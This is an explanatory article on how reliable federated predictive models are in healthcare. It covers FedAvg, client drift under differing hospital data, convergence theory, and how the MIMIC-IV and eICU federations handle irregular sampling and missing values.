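# How reliable are federated predictive models when hospitals and regions hold different kinds of data?

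## What is a federated health model, and what does non-i.i.d. data mean?

Federated learning trains one predictive model on data that stay in many separate places. A federated health model is a model trained this way on health records. It might estimate a patient's risk of dying in intensive care, or the number of infections in a region next week. Each participant, or client, keeps its own records and trains a copy of the model on them. A client can be a hospital, a single care unit, a health authority or a patient's device. A central server coordinates the training by exchanging the model's parameters with the clients. These parameters are the numbers that determine how the model turns measurements into a prediction.

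The term "federated learning" comes from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, who wanted to improve phone keyboards and photo apps without uploading what people typed or photographed. For hospitals, the obstacles to pooling records are privacy law, institutional policy and the cost of a central repository, as Tertulino, Alencar and Almeida note in *Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm* (2026). A federation of hospitals is also much smaller than one of phones, and its members are more consistently available. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives a typical range of 2 to 100 organisations, nearly all of them always available, compared with up to ten billion devices that drop in and out.

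### One round of training

Three hospitals might train a shared model to predict which patients will die in hospital. A server sends each hospital the same starting model. Each hospital trains it on its own patients, usually passing through its records several times and adjusting the parameters a little after each batch. The hospitals send their adjusted parameters back, and the server combines them into a new shared model. This completes one round, and the next starts from the new model. Tertulino and colleagues ran 50 rounds, with three passes through the local records in each.

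The method of combining is the aggregation rule. The standard one is federated averaging, or FedAvg:

$$w^{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k^{t+1}$$

$w_k^{t+1}$ stands for the parameters that hospital $k$ returns in round $t$, $n_k$ for its number of training records, and $n$ for the total number at all hospitals. Suppose hospital A has 6,000 records, B has 3,000 and C has 1,000, and one parameter is the weight on blood lactate (a marker of poor oxygen supply to the tissues). After local training, A returns 0.40 for this parameter, B returns 0.60 and C returns 1.20. The new shared value is 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 1.20 = 0.54, whereas an unweighted average would be 0.73. Hospital C, where lactate seems to matter most, gets back less than half the value it sent. A real network has thousands of parameters, and the server averages each one this way.

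Hospitals are weighted by their number of records because the usual aim is to minimise the average error over everybody's records, so a hospital with six times the records counts six times as much. McMahan and colleagues show that if each hospital took a single training step, computed on all its records, the weighted average would equal one step of ordinary training on the pooled records. Taking several steps per round reduces communication, but the equality then fails because each copy moves towards the optimum for its own hospital (client drift). Even without drift, the aim favours large hospitals, as Mehrjou, Soleymani and colleagues point out in *Federated Learning in Multi-Center Critical Care Research* (2022). Other aggregation rules change the weights, the local training or the server's step.

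### How health clients differ

Data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when every record is drawn independently from the same distribution. If someone assigned all the patients to the three hospitals at random, each hospital's patients would resemble the whole group, apart from chance differences. A model's expected error at any one hospital would then equal its error over all three. McMahan and colleagues call data non-i.i.d. when this equality doesn't hold, in which case the error at one client can be an arbitrarily bad guide to the overall error.

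Patients are not randomly assigned to hospitals. Avent and colleagues use probability distributions to classify the departures from i.i.d. data. If $x$ is a patient's recorded characteristics and $y$ is the outcome, client $i$ has a joint distribution $P_i(x,y) = P_i(x)\,P_i(y \mid x)$, and either factor can vary from client to client.

The simplest difference between hospitals is the number of records they hold. *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) covers 17,022 patients from 21 Brazilian hospitals, the smallest of which had 86 patients. FedAvg would give that hospital a weight of about half a percent.

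Patient characteristics, $P_i(x)$, differ between hospitals. For example, a hospital in a retirement town admits older people than one beside a university. Clinicians call the mix of patients' ages, illnesses, severity and treatments the case mix. The frequency of the outcome, $P_i(y)$, usually varies with the case mix. A hospital that mainly treats heart-surgery patients will have a lower death rate than one that takes general medical emergencies. *Adaptive Bayesian Partner Selection for Federated Clinical Centers* (2026) reports a mortality of about 3% in a cardiovascular intensive care unit and 15% in a medical one.

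A difference in $P_i(y \mid x)$, the relation between characteristics and outcome, is harder to handle. Suppose two hospitals have equally ill patients, but one transfers dying patients to a hospice while the other cares for them to the end. Patients with identical measurements will then die in hospital at different rates, and no single model can be right for both hospitals unless something in the record distinguishes them. Avent and colleagues conclude that one shared model is, at least in principle, the right goal when only $P_i(x)$ differs, but that some form of personalised model, adapted to a client or a group of similar clients, may be essential when $P_i(y \mid x)$ differs.

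Health data add a difference in the measurement process, which cuts across these categories because it changes the record while the patient stays the same. It has at least three parts:

- The sampling interval, or time between measurements. Portugal reported new COVID-19 cases weekly while Macau and Guangdong had daily figures, so Liu, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning for Cross-Regional Epidemic Forecasting with Asynchronous Outbreaks*, smoothed the Portuguese series twice to make it look daily.
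- Missingness. In eICU, a public database of American intensive-care stays, 27% of hospitals have no records of drug infusions at all, and 89% have no microbiology, according to Pollard, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *The eICU Collaborative Research Database*.
- Coding. In the same database an entry for controlled type II diabetes maps to a standard diagnosis code. A bare entry of "diabetes mellitus" maps to none, since the type is unclear. A hospital whose staff choose the shorter entry will seem to have fewer coded diabetics.

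Missing values are also informative. Tertulino and colleagues filled gaps in the laboratory results with the median (a form of imputation), but they also gave the model a flag for each test that nobody had ordered, because a doctor's decision not to order a test is a clue about the patient. The meaning of that decision can depend on the hospital's habits.

Health data also violate independence, because one patient may have several stays and today's case count resembles yesterday's. Tertulino and colleagues handled repeat stays by putting all of a patient's stays in either the training set or the test set. Shuffling records within a client fixes most ordering problems during training, according to Avent and colleagues, but it doesn't correct for a distribution that changes over months. They also expect real federations to have several of these differences at once, whereas most artificial tests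 up to 2019 had varied only the outcome labels.

### MIMIC-IV and eICU

Two public databases supply most of the evidence on intensive care. MIMIC-IV comes from one hospital, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that covers 2008 to 2019 and has 73,181 intensive-care stays. Patients died in hospital after 11.6% of them. A later version runs to 2022. eICU has 200,859 unit stays at 208 hospitals across the United States in 2014 and 2015, so researchers can treat each hospital as a separate site in a federation. To use MIMIC-IV this way, they have to split it into sites themselves, typically by care unit, as *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* (2025) does.

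Tertulino and colleagues built both kinds of federation with the same predictors, using every care unit or hospital with at least 100 deaths as a client. Overall mortality in MIMIC-IV is so low because they included all adult admissions, even those without an intensive care stay.

| | MIMIC-IV, 12 care units | eICU, 49 hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 475,570 | 99,987 |
| Stays per client | 875 to 374,252 | 808 to 5,499 |
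| Largest client's share | 78.7% | 5.5% |
| Mortality overall | 2.35% | 9.97% |
| Mortality per client | 0.3% to 20.3% | 5.3% to 17.5% |

On these figures, the single hospital is the harsher test of imbalance, but it is a weaker test of differences in measurement. The Boston intensive care units all belong to one institution and used the same bedside information system for the whole period. Splitting the hospital therefore gives clients with different patients and death rates but largely the same way of recording them. eICU hospitals each have their own workflows and documentation, so the completeness of their records varies. Some of the Boston "clients" are not clinical units (one is the Discharge Lounge), and Tertulino and colleagues say that their care-unit federation is no substitute for independent institutions.

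Splitting a dataset more finely does not necessarily make the parts differ more. *Adaptive Bayesian Partner Selection for Federated Clinical Centers* divides MIMIC-IV into 230 artificial centres by care unit and two-year window. But MIMIC-IV disguises dates by shifting each patient's by a random offset, so a window mixes patients from different real years and probably acts much like a random split. The divergence in mortality between centres, which is zero for identical distributions, supports this, averaging 0.0066 between different units and 0.0009 within a unit. A purely random split is an even weaker test of how federated learning handles differing data. In *Privacy-first health research with federated learning*, Sadilek, Liu and colleagues (2021) grouped patients from an earlier version of MIMIC at random into 20 clients and got almost the same accuracy as with pooled data, as expected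 when clients differ by little more than size and chance.

eICU has limits of its own. All its hospitals used one company's remote-monitoring service, and the archive keeps bedside-monitor readings as five-minute medians for every hospital, which levels out one of the differences at issue. Mehrjou and colleagues found that longer local training improved their shared model, where strongly differing clients should have made it worse. They infer that eICU hospitals are not very different after all, and expect a federation across countries to be harder.

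### Events, series and the three-way comparison

Some health models predict an event, such as death in hospital or sepsis. They output a risk between 0 and 1, often using data from the first 24 hours of a stay. Others forecast a series, such as a region's cases or a patient's glucose, from its recent values. *Differentially private federated learning for localized control of infectious disease dynamics* (2025) treats counties as clients and predicts future COVID-19 cases from a sliding window of recent counts. A forecasting model depends on the order and spacing of its inputs, so a difference in sampling interval affects it directly. An event model that uses one average per laboratory test over the first day is less sensitive to spacing, though a missing test still harms its predictions.

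For either job, it is informative to compare three models: a local model trained on one client's data, a pooled model trained on all the records brought together, and the shared model produced by federated training. The gap between shared and local is what a client gains by joining. The gap between pooled and shared is what is lost by leaving the records where they are. In practice nobody can build the pooled model, so researchers turn to public data. *Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia* reports all three for predicting death within a year. The AUC, a ranking score explained below, was 0.747 for local models, 0.758 for the best federated method (which included some local adaptation) and 0.762 for the best pooled model. The pooled model does not always score highest, though. For cancer in the same cohorts, the federated method scored 0.784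 and the pooled model 0.779.

Models need to be tested on the same patients to be compared fairly. In the Boston federation, the same shared model reached an AUC of 0.893 on a medicine ward and 0.776 in the surgical intensive care unit. Comparing a local model tested only on the ward with a shared model tested at every site would therefore mostly measure how hard it is, in each group of patients, to distinguish those who have the outcome from those who don't.

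### What counts as reliable

Reliability has four parts that a study can test: accuracy at each client and on average, calibration, stability during training, and performance at new clients or later dates.

For models that predict events, the usual measure of accuracy is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), also known as the C-statistic. Among all pairs of patients in which one had the outcome and the other did not, the AUC is the share in which the model gave the higher risk to the patient who had it, as *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* explains. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. An average can hide considerable variation between hospitals. The best shared model of Tertulino and colleagues had an AUC of 0.819 over all 49 eICU hospitals, but its AUC at individual hospitals ranged from 0.772 to 0.871.

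When deaths are rare, a model can rank most pairs of patients correctly and still raise many false alarms. The AUC-PR (area under the precision-recall curve) is then more informative. Precision is the share of flagged patients who die, recall is the share of deaths that the model flags, and the AUC-PR summarises the trade-off between them over all thresholds. Random guessing gives an AUC-PR roughly equal to the frequency of the outcome, so the score is hard to interpret without that frequency, and comparing it between clients with different death rates is risky. In Boston, with 2.35% mortality, the best shared model had an AUC of 0.886 but an AUC-PR of only 0.283. In eICU, with almost 10% mortality, the AUC was lower, at 0.819, but the AUC-PR was higher, at 0.418.

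The measure for forecasts is the normalised root mean square error (nRMSE), which is the square root of the average squared daily error, divided by the highest value in the series. Squaring gives large errors more weight, and the division makes it possible to compare results for Macau and Portugal. The shared model of Liu and colleagues had an nRMSE of 0.028, a typical error of about 3% of the peak.

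Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome. Good ranking does not guarantee good calibration, since halving every predicted risk leaves the AUC unchanged but makes a well-calibrated model understate risk by half. A model can also overstate some risks and understate others. *Perioperative risk scores* describes a model whose predictions are too extreme, near 100% for a group in which 75% have the event and near 0% for a group in which 25% do. A shared model can be well calibrated over the whole federation but miscalibrated at most of its hospitals, if it overstates risk at some and understates it at others.

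Stability describes how a shared model's performance changes during training. The model may improve for a few rounds and then get worse, so its quality depends on when training stops. In the Boston federation, FedAvg peaked around the seventh round on average, and its AUC was 0.084 lower at the fiftieth round than at its best round. In eICU, the choice of round hardly mattered.

The last test is the closest to actual use, because a hospital that adopts a finished model may not have helped train it, and will in any case use it on later patients. Tertulino and colleagues split patients at random within the same hospitals, which does not test for either difference. Testing on a later period covers the change in time. Liu and colleagues did this by training on the first 328 days of their series and testing on the next 83, which included China's largest outbreak. To test a model on new clients,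 researchers have to leave whole hospitals out of training, or train on one database and test on another.

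## Why does averaging models go wrong when clients differ?

Client drift begins with the second local step of a round. *SCAFFOLD* (Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues, 2019) explains that the server's average then moves towards the average of the hospitals' own optima, which is usually not the optimum for all the records together. A one-parameter model is enough to show how large the error can be and what causes it.

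### Two hospitals and one parameter

Suppose hospitals A and B have equal weight and train a single parameter $w$. Their losses, the errors that training tries to reduce, are

$$F_A(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}(w-0)^2, \qquad F_B(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 4\,(w-10)^2.$$

On its own, A would choose $w=0$ and B would choose $w=10$. The factor of 4 is B's curvature, which makes B's loss four times A's when each is the same distance from its own optimum. The slopes of the two losses, $w$ and $4(w-10)$, cancel at $w=8$. This is the joint optimum, which pooled training would find.

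A training step moves the parameter downhill by the step size times the slope. With a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies A's distance from 0 by 0.9 and B's distance from 10 by 0.6. Suppose the server starts at 8, the best possible value. After one step, A is at 7.2 and B is at 8.8, so the average is still 8. After ten steps, A has moved to 2.79, while B, which started only 2 away from 10, is at 9.99. Their average is now 6.39, which is worse than the starting value. The next two rounds give 6.10 and 6.05, and the model settles at 6.04.

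To find the resting value for any number of local steps $K$, note that A returns $0.9^K w$ and B returns $10 + 0.6^K(w-10)$. The shared model stops changing when the average of the two equals $w$, which gives

$$w_\infty = \frac{10\,(1-0.6^K)}{(1-0.9^K)+(1-0.6^K)}.$$

| Local steps per round | Resting value | Loss at A | Loss at B | Average loss | Rounds to settle* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.00 | 32.0 | 8.0 | 20.0 | 24 |
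| 2 | 7.71 | 29.7 | 10.5 | 20.1 | 13 |
| 5 | 6.93 | 24.0 | 18.9 | 21.4 | 6 |
| 10 | 6.04 | 18.2 | 31.3 | 24.8 | 4 |
| Until each reaches its own optimum | 5.00 | 12.5 | 50.0 | 31.3 | 1 |

*Rounds needed to come within 0.01 of the resting value, starting from 0.

Several local steps are worth taking because they reduce the number of rounds, from 24 to 4 with ten steps (last column). They also raise the average loss, but only hospital B does worse. Hospital A does better under drift because the model ends up closer to A's own optimum.

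The error arises because taking more local steps distorts the weights given to the two optima. The resting value is a weighted average of these optima, with weights $1-0.9^K$ for A and $1-0.6^K$ for B after $K$ steps. After one step the weights are 0.1 and 0.4, and their 1 to 4 ratio is correct because it matches the curvatures. After ten steps they are 0.65 and 0.99, and both approach 1 as $K$ grows. B should still count four times as much as A, but B cannot go past its own optimum within a round, so its steeper loss adds little to its weight once it gets close.

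*Convergence and Accuracy Trade-Offs in Federated Learning and Meta-Learning* (Charles and Konečný, 2021) proves that for quadratic losses like these, local training is equivalent to ordinary training on a surrogate loss. Settings such as the step size determine how easy the surrogate is to minimise and how well it matches the true loss. *What Makes Local Updates Effective* (Patel, 2025) derives the resting point for any number of hospitals and parameters, and shows that FedAvg approaches it very quickly. Running more rounds therefore brings the model closer to 6.04, not to 8.

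More rounds can even make the shared model worse. With two local steps and a start at 10, the shared value after four rounds is 7.98, which is almost perfect, but it then keeps falling to 7.71. The Boston federation, where FedAvg peaked around the seventh round and then got worse, fits this pattern, although overfitting could produce it too. Drift could also explain the oscillating loss in the three-region COVID-19 study by Liu and colleagues.

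### Differing optima are not enough

Drift biases FedAvg in this example because the hospitals' curvatures differ as well as their optima. If B's curvature were 1, like A's, and the optima were still 0 and 10, both hospitals would cover the same fraction of the distance to their own optimum in each round, so their weights would be equal for every $K$. FedAvg would then settle at 5, which would also be the joint optimum, so there would be no bias even though the optima are just as far apart.

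A difference in curvature alone is not enough either. If both optima were 10, both hospitals' models would move toward 10 and their average would reach it. Patel's bound on the distance between the resting point and the joint optimum therefore contains the product of the difference in optima and the difference in curvature. The bound is zero if either difference is zero, or if $K=1$.

This analysis assumes that every hospital takes the same number of steps. In practice hospitals usually make the same number of passes through their records, so with equal batch sizes a hospital with ten times the records takes ten times the steps. Li, Yang and colleagues (2019) note in *On the Convergence of FedAvg on Non-IID Data* that the original algorithm fixes the number of passes, while their theory fixes the number of steps. For example, if two hospitals have curvature 1 and the larger has ten times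 the records, the larger might take ten steps of size 0.1 while the smaller takes one. The smaller hospital's optimum then gets a weight of 1.5%, although its share of the records is 9.1%.

### How sparse records change the curvature

In linear regression with a single feature $x$, a hospital's curvature is the average of $x^2$ over its patients, a special case of the formula in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Das and colleagues, 2022). Suppose the feature is blood lactate, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A hospital that measures it in every patient has a curvature of 1. A hospital that measures it in a quarter of its patients and fills the gaps with the mean has a curvature of 0.25, because $x$ is 0 for the other three quarters. The ratio of the two curvatures is 4, as in the example.

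For two such hospitals of equal size, the joint optimum gives the sparse hospital's estimate of the lactate effect a weight of 20%, which is sensible because that estimate rests on a quarter as many measurements. At a step size of 0.1, FedAvg raises the weight to 26% with ten local steps per round and to 48% with a hundred. Long local training therefore gives the poorly measured estimate almost as much weight as the well measured one. This causes bias only if the two hospitals' estimates differ, which they often will because their doctors order the test for different patients.

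When a hospital never records a feature, its loss has zero curvature in that direction, so it returns the weight on that feature exactly as it received it. Patel analyses an extreme case in which two clients share the same optimum but each has curvature in only one of two directions, much as if each hospital recorded only one of two tests. Averaging introduces no bias here, but it is slow. Even with unlimited local training, each round only halves the remaining error, because only one of the two clients moves in each direction. The example also supports federation, since neither client can find the joint optimum alone, however long it trains.

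In models that predict events, curvature also depends on how common the event is. In logistic regression, the standard model for a yes-or-no outcome, a patient with predicted risk $p$ contributes $p(1-p)x^2$ to the curvature. Death rates in MIMIC-IV are roughly 3% in the cardiovascular intensive care unit and 15% in the medical one. At those risks, $p(1-p)$ is about 0.03 and 0.13, so two units with equally complete records can differ fourfold in curvature because patients die more often in one.

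### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Li and colleagues proved that FedAvg can reach the joint optimum on non-i.i.d. data, under four assumptions. Each client's loss must be smooth, meaning its slope does not change abruptly, and strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards everywhere by at least some minimum amount. The random error from training on small batches must have bounded variance, and the slopes must stay bounded in size during training. Regularised linear and logistic regression satisfy the first two assumptions, but the losses of neural networks are generally not strongly convex.

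After $T$ training steps, the expected excess loss is guaranteed to be at most proportional to $1/T$. Differences between clients raise the constant of proportionality but do not prevent convergence. One term in that constant measures disagreement as the minimum of the joint loss minus the average of the clients' own minima. In the two-hospital example this difference is 20, because each hospital could reach a loss of zero alone. Another term grows with the square of the number of extra local steps. The number of rounds needed should therefore fall and then rise as local training gets longer. Li and colleagues saw this pattern in logistic regression experiments on unbalanced data, but not on a balanced set of handwritten digits.

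For FedAvg to reach the optimum, the step size has to shrink as training proceeds. Li and colleagues constructed a regression problem in which FedAvg with a fixed step size $\eta$ and $E>1$ local steps stops at a distance of at least order $(E-1)\eta$ from the optimum, even when every client uses all its data at every step. In the two-hospital example with ten local steps, cutting the step size from 0.1 to 0.01 moves the resting value closer to the optimum, from 6.04 to 7.78. But each round then makes only about as much progress as a single step of size 0.1, so most of the saving in communication is lost.

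Karimireddy and colleagues replaced the limit on the size of the slopes with a limit on how much they differ between clients. At every value of the parameters, the average of the clients' squared slopes may be at most $G^2 + c\,s^2$, where $s$ is the slope of the joint loss and $c$ is a constant. At the joint optimum $s$ is zero, so $G$ limits the disagreement that remains. In the example the two slopes there are 8 and −8, so $G$ must be at least 8. If all clients take part and use all their data at each step, the number of rounds needed to bring the error below $\epsilon$ grows in proportion to $G/\sqrt{\epsilon}$, plus a term that hardly depends on $\epsilon$. A hundredfold reduction in error then takes about ten times as many rounds. Ordinary training with one step per round is eventually much faster, because it shrinks the error by a constant factor each round.

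They also proved that this slowdown is unavoidable for some problems. Their example has two clients, one with a curved loss and one with a linear loss, so unequal curvature causes the slowdown here too. Their upper bound extends to non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, but there it guarantees only that FedAvg will approach a point where the joint loss is flat, which need not be its lowest point.

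Recent theory puts the difference in curvature at the centre. Patel, Stich and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Smoothness Constant?*, compare FedAvg with a method in which all clients compute their slopes at the same shared model, so that no drift can occur. Leaving out random error, the drift-free method has an error of order $HB^2/R$ after $R$ rounds, where $H$ is the largest curvature and $B$ now stands for the distance from the start to the optimum. More local computation doesn't reduce it. For FedAvg with $K$ local steps they prove a bound of order

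$$\frac{HB^2}{KR} + \frac{\tau B^2}{\sqrt{R}} + \frac{\zeta_\star B}{\sqrt{R}},$$

where $\tau$ is the difference in curvature between clients and $\zeta_\star$ the typical size of their slopes at the joint optimum. Local steps divide the first term by $K$, and the other two terms are the cost of the clients' differences. The result holds for all smooth convex losses, and the paper's lower bounds show that it is nearly the best possible.

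*Faster to the Wrong Answer* (Wang, 2026) gives the exact maximum distance between the resting point and the joint optimum for quadratic losses. For curvatures between 1 and 4 and a typical slope of 8 at the joint optimum, complete local training can miss the optimum by at most 3. The two-hospital example is therefore a worst case, since it settles at 5 when the optimum is 8. With ten local steps the limit is 2.00, and the example misses by 1.96. Wang also proves that at any given speed of convergence, no choice of step size or number of local steps can improve on this worst case. The same is true of FedProx, which penalises movement away from the server's model and so lands between 5 and 8 in the example. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) explains why SCAFFOLD is not bound by this limit: each client stores a correction that ideally makes its slope zero at the joint optimum.

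### Is the worst case typical?

Wang and colleagues argue that such bounds are too pessimistic for practical use. Most of the bounds add up the sizes of the clients' deviations, but the server adds up the deviations themselves, which can cancel. They propose a direct measure called the average drift at optimum, which is the average distance and direction the clients move when each starts at the joint optimum and trains locally. In the two-hospital example, ten steps move A by −5.21 and B by +1.99, an average of −1.61. The movements would cancel exactly if the curvatures were equal.

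They measured this on two public federated datasets, one of handwritten characters and one of questions and answers from a programming website. The average drift stayed close to zero as the number of local steps rose, while the conventional bound on it kept growing. At rounds 50 and 100 of training on the handwriting data, the bound was about ten times the true value. They also prove that FedAvg converges as fast on non-i.i.d. data as on i.i.d. data if the average drift is zero.

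This is good evidence that the bounds are loose, but it only partly applies to hospitals. Wang and colleagues' theoretical explanation assumes that all clients share the same relation between characteristics and outcome, $P(y \mid x)$, and differ only in their mix of patients. The clients' optima then differ only by chance, and these deviations cancel out when there are many clients. They cancel far less across ten hospitals than across thousands of phones. Hospitals that discharge dying patients to hospices at different rates also do not share the same $P(y \mid x)$.

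Mehrjou and colleagues ran the main test of longer local training on hospital data. They found that it generally helped across 15 groups of eICU hospitals, which ranged from only small hospitals to only large ones. But two features of the design make harm hard to see. They scored the model on 30% of the whole dataset, so a gain at one hospital could offset a loss at another, as with A and B. They also used the AUC, which does not change when every patient's predicted risk shifts up or down together. The result rules out a collapse in how well the model ranks eICU patients on average, but it does not rule out a bias against particular hospitals.

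A real gap between the federated and the pooled model may have causes other than differences between hospitals. *Characterizing Client-Independent Stationary Bias for SCAFFOLD and FedAvg in Federated Learning* (2026) analyses a bias that both methods have even when all clients have identical losses. Training on small random batches makes each client's local path noisy, and the noise does not average out when the loss is not quadratic. Reducing drift also does not always improve the model. Sun and Tao (2026), in *A Consistency Principle for Federated Learning*, cite published image-recognition experiments in which a smaller discrepancy between clients came with lower accuracy.

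### Should one model serve every hospital?

Even if an aggregation rule removed drift completely, the two hospitals would get a shared value of 8, and A would have a loss of 32, compared with zero for its own model. No improvement in averaging can change that, because 8 minimises the hospitals' combined loss rather than A's. Wang and colleagues conclude that when the average drift is very large, users may do better to train personalised models than to look for a better optimiser.

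In the example, A knows its own optimum exactly. A real hospital has to estimate it from a limited number of patients, which is why sharing can be worthwhile. The simplest prediction is the average of some outcome, such as a recovery score with a standard deviation of 10 points. If a hospital with 100 patients uses its own average, its expected squared error is $10^2/100 = 1$. The average of a pool of 1,000 patients has an expected squared sampling error of only $10^2/1000 = 0.1$, but it estimates the pool's mean, which differs from the hospital's by some amount $\delta$. Its expected squared error for this hospital is therefore $0.1+\delta^2$. Sharing gives a lower error if $\delta^2 < 0.9$, which means the hospital's mean differs from the pool's by less than about 0.95 points.

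With ten times as many patients everywhere, the hospital's own error falls to 0.1 and the pool's to $0.01+\delta^2$, so the limit falls to 0.30 points. In general, sharing wins when

$$\delta^2 < \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n}-\frac{1}{N}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, $n$ the hospital's number of patients and $N$ the pool's. A small hospital can gain from a pool that suits it rather badly, while a large one gains only from a pool that closely resembles it. More data from other hospitals helps less than one might expect: even with an infinite pool, the limit for the hospital with 100 patients would rise only from 0.95 to 1. Models with many parameters have more to estimate, so for them sampling error is larger and sharing can pay at greater distances.

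Drift also changes $\delta$. In the two-hospital example, full local training moves the shared value from 2 to 5 away from B's optimum, and from 8 to 5 away from A's. One hospital could therefore lose by joining a federation whose pooled model would have served it well, while another could gain from the same error.

The hospital doesn't know $\delta$ and has to estimate it from the difference between its own average and the pool's. If the pool includes its own patients, the standard error of that difference is $\sigma\sqrt{1/n-1/N}$, which equals the break-even distance. A hospital at that distance would find a statistically significant difference, at the usual 5% level, only about one time in six, so failing to find one is weak evidence that the shared model suits it.

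## What happens when hospitals measure at different intervals or leave values missing?

FedAvg averages parameters position by position, so every hospital has to give its model the same inputs in the same order. For a model that uses the first six hours in intensive care, the inputs might be six heart rates, one for each hour. A hospital that measures hourly has all six, while one that measures every three hours has only two. Düsing and Cimiano (2025) point out in *Federated Markov Imputation* that hospitals therefore have to agree on one time grid, and that those with coarser data have to impute more values to fit it.

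### One model, one time grid

The share of missing values depends on the spacing of the time grid as well as on the records. *A Review of Deep Learning Methods for Irregularly Sampled Medical Time Series* (Sun, Hong and colleagues, 2020) defines the missing rate as the proportion of time points without a value. On an hourly grid, this rate exceeds 90% in MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV. In a COVID-19 dataset, it falls below 50% only when the time points are more than a day apart. Most of these values were never measured, because a bedside monitor records heart rate every few seconds but staff may test blood acidity only every few days.

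Researchers usually choose a common time interval for the data before training starts. For example, the preprocessing in *FedEHR-Gen*, a 2026 method for generating synthetic records, converts patient stays at 20 large eICU hospitals into series with one fixed interval. Differences in measurement between the hospitals then appear only as different amounts of imputed data.

A recurrent network carries an internal state from one time step to the next, so it can accept series of any length, but its learned parameters depend on the interval between steps. Suppose the best model forgets 10% of its state per hour. A client with hourly data learns to keep 0.9 of the state at each step, and a client with three-hourly data learns to keep 0.9³, or 0.73. If they have equal weight, FedAvg gives both of them 0.81. After three hours, the hourly client then keeps only 54% of its state and the other client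 keeps 81%, when both should keep 73%. This happens even if their patients are identical. *Federated Learning of Spiking Neural Networks under Heterogeneous Temporal Resolutions* (2026) describes the same conflict in networks whose units keep a state over time, and examines how clients should convert their parameters before averaging. The conversion is easy in this example because each client can express forgetting as a continuous rate per hour. Both then send 0.105, and the average is correct.

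### What a missing test can mean

Statisticians classify missing values by their cause. If a laboratory drops a tube, the value is missing completely at random. If doctors test older patients more often and age is recorded, the value is missing at random, because the recorded ages explain the gap. A value is missing not at random when the gap depends on the value itself. Kazijevs and Samad (2023), in *Deep Imputation of Missing Values in Time Series Health Data*, note that values missing not at random are common in medicine, since doctors don't order a test when they expect a normal result. Most imputation studies still test their methods on values deleted completely at random, which is the easiest case.

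Suppose hospital B orders a lactate test only for the quarter of its patients whom doctors suspect of being in shock. These patients average 4.0 mmol/L, and the others would average 1.2 if anyone tested them. If B fills the gaps with its own recorded mean, every untested patient gets a value of 4.0, as if they were all in shock. Hospital A has identical patients but tests everyone, so its mean is 1.9. Using A's mean instead would make B's filled-in values much more accurate, though untested patients would still look sicker than they are.

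With a missingness flag like those of Tertulino and colleagues (1 for an imputed value, 0 otherwise), the model can learn that untested patients at B are at lower risk. In a linear model with a flag, the choice of imputed value doesn't matter at a single hospital, because the weight on the flag can compensate for any constant. It does matter in a federation, because hospitals may impute different values. If two hospitals use their own means of 4.0 and 1.9, and the weight on lactate is 0.5, their flags need weights that differ by 1.05 even when a missing test means the same thing at both. Imputing with one agreed value removes this artificial difference.

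No fill-in value can correct for missing values that mean different things at different hospitals. At a hospital with no lactate analyser, the missing-value flag is always 1, so it identifies the hospital but gives no information about the patient. At A the flag is always 0, and A returns its weight unchanged. The shared weight then combines clinical judgement at B with the other hospital's lack of equipment. Surveillance data need a similar distinction, because a zero in a small German community is usually a real count, while a day between Portugal's weekly reports is missing data.

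### Filling the gaps or doing without them

Suppose a unit records heart rate every three hours and its patients average 85 beats a minute. For one patient it records 120 and then 108. An hourly model could receive any of the following:

| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Hour 5 | Hour 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 120 | – | – | 108 | – | – |
| Filled with the unit's mean | 120 | 85 | 85 | 108 | 85 | 85 |
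| Last value carried forward | 120 | 120 | 120 | 108 | 108 | 108 |
| Last value decaying to the mean | 120 | 117 | 114 | 108 | 106 | 104 |
| Missingness flag | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hours since last reading | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Filling with the mean creates a drop of 35 beats within an hour and a later rebound, neither of which happened. Carrying the last value forward avoids false swings, but the value gets less reliable with age. The decaying version is a compromise that Kazijevs and Samad describe as the starting point of one imputation network:

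$$\hat{x}_t = \gamma_t\, x_{\text{last}} + (1-\gamma_t)\,\bar{x}, \qquad \gamma_t = e^{-\max(0,\;W\delta_t + b)}.$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the time since the last reading, $\bar{x}$ is the variable's mean, and training determines $W$ and $b$. The table uses $W=0.1$ per hour and $b=0$, so the last reading has a weight of 90% after one hour and 82% after two. After a day its weight would be 9%.

The last two rows can accompany any of the imputed series. If the time since the last reading is an input, a network can learn how quickly to discount an old value. Some recurrent networks use this time to weaken the link between readings that are far apart in time. These networks can also work on the original readings without a grid. Sun and colleagues conclude that neither filling a regular grid nor modelling the irregular times directly is better in general.

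The simplest remedy is a coarser time grid. With three-hour averages, units that measure every one, two or three hours all have a value in both halves of the six-hour window, so the difference in intervals doesn't require imputation. But the hourly units reduce six values to two and lose any short-lived change. That loss should matter less for predicting death during a long stay than for predicting a condition that develops within hours.

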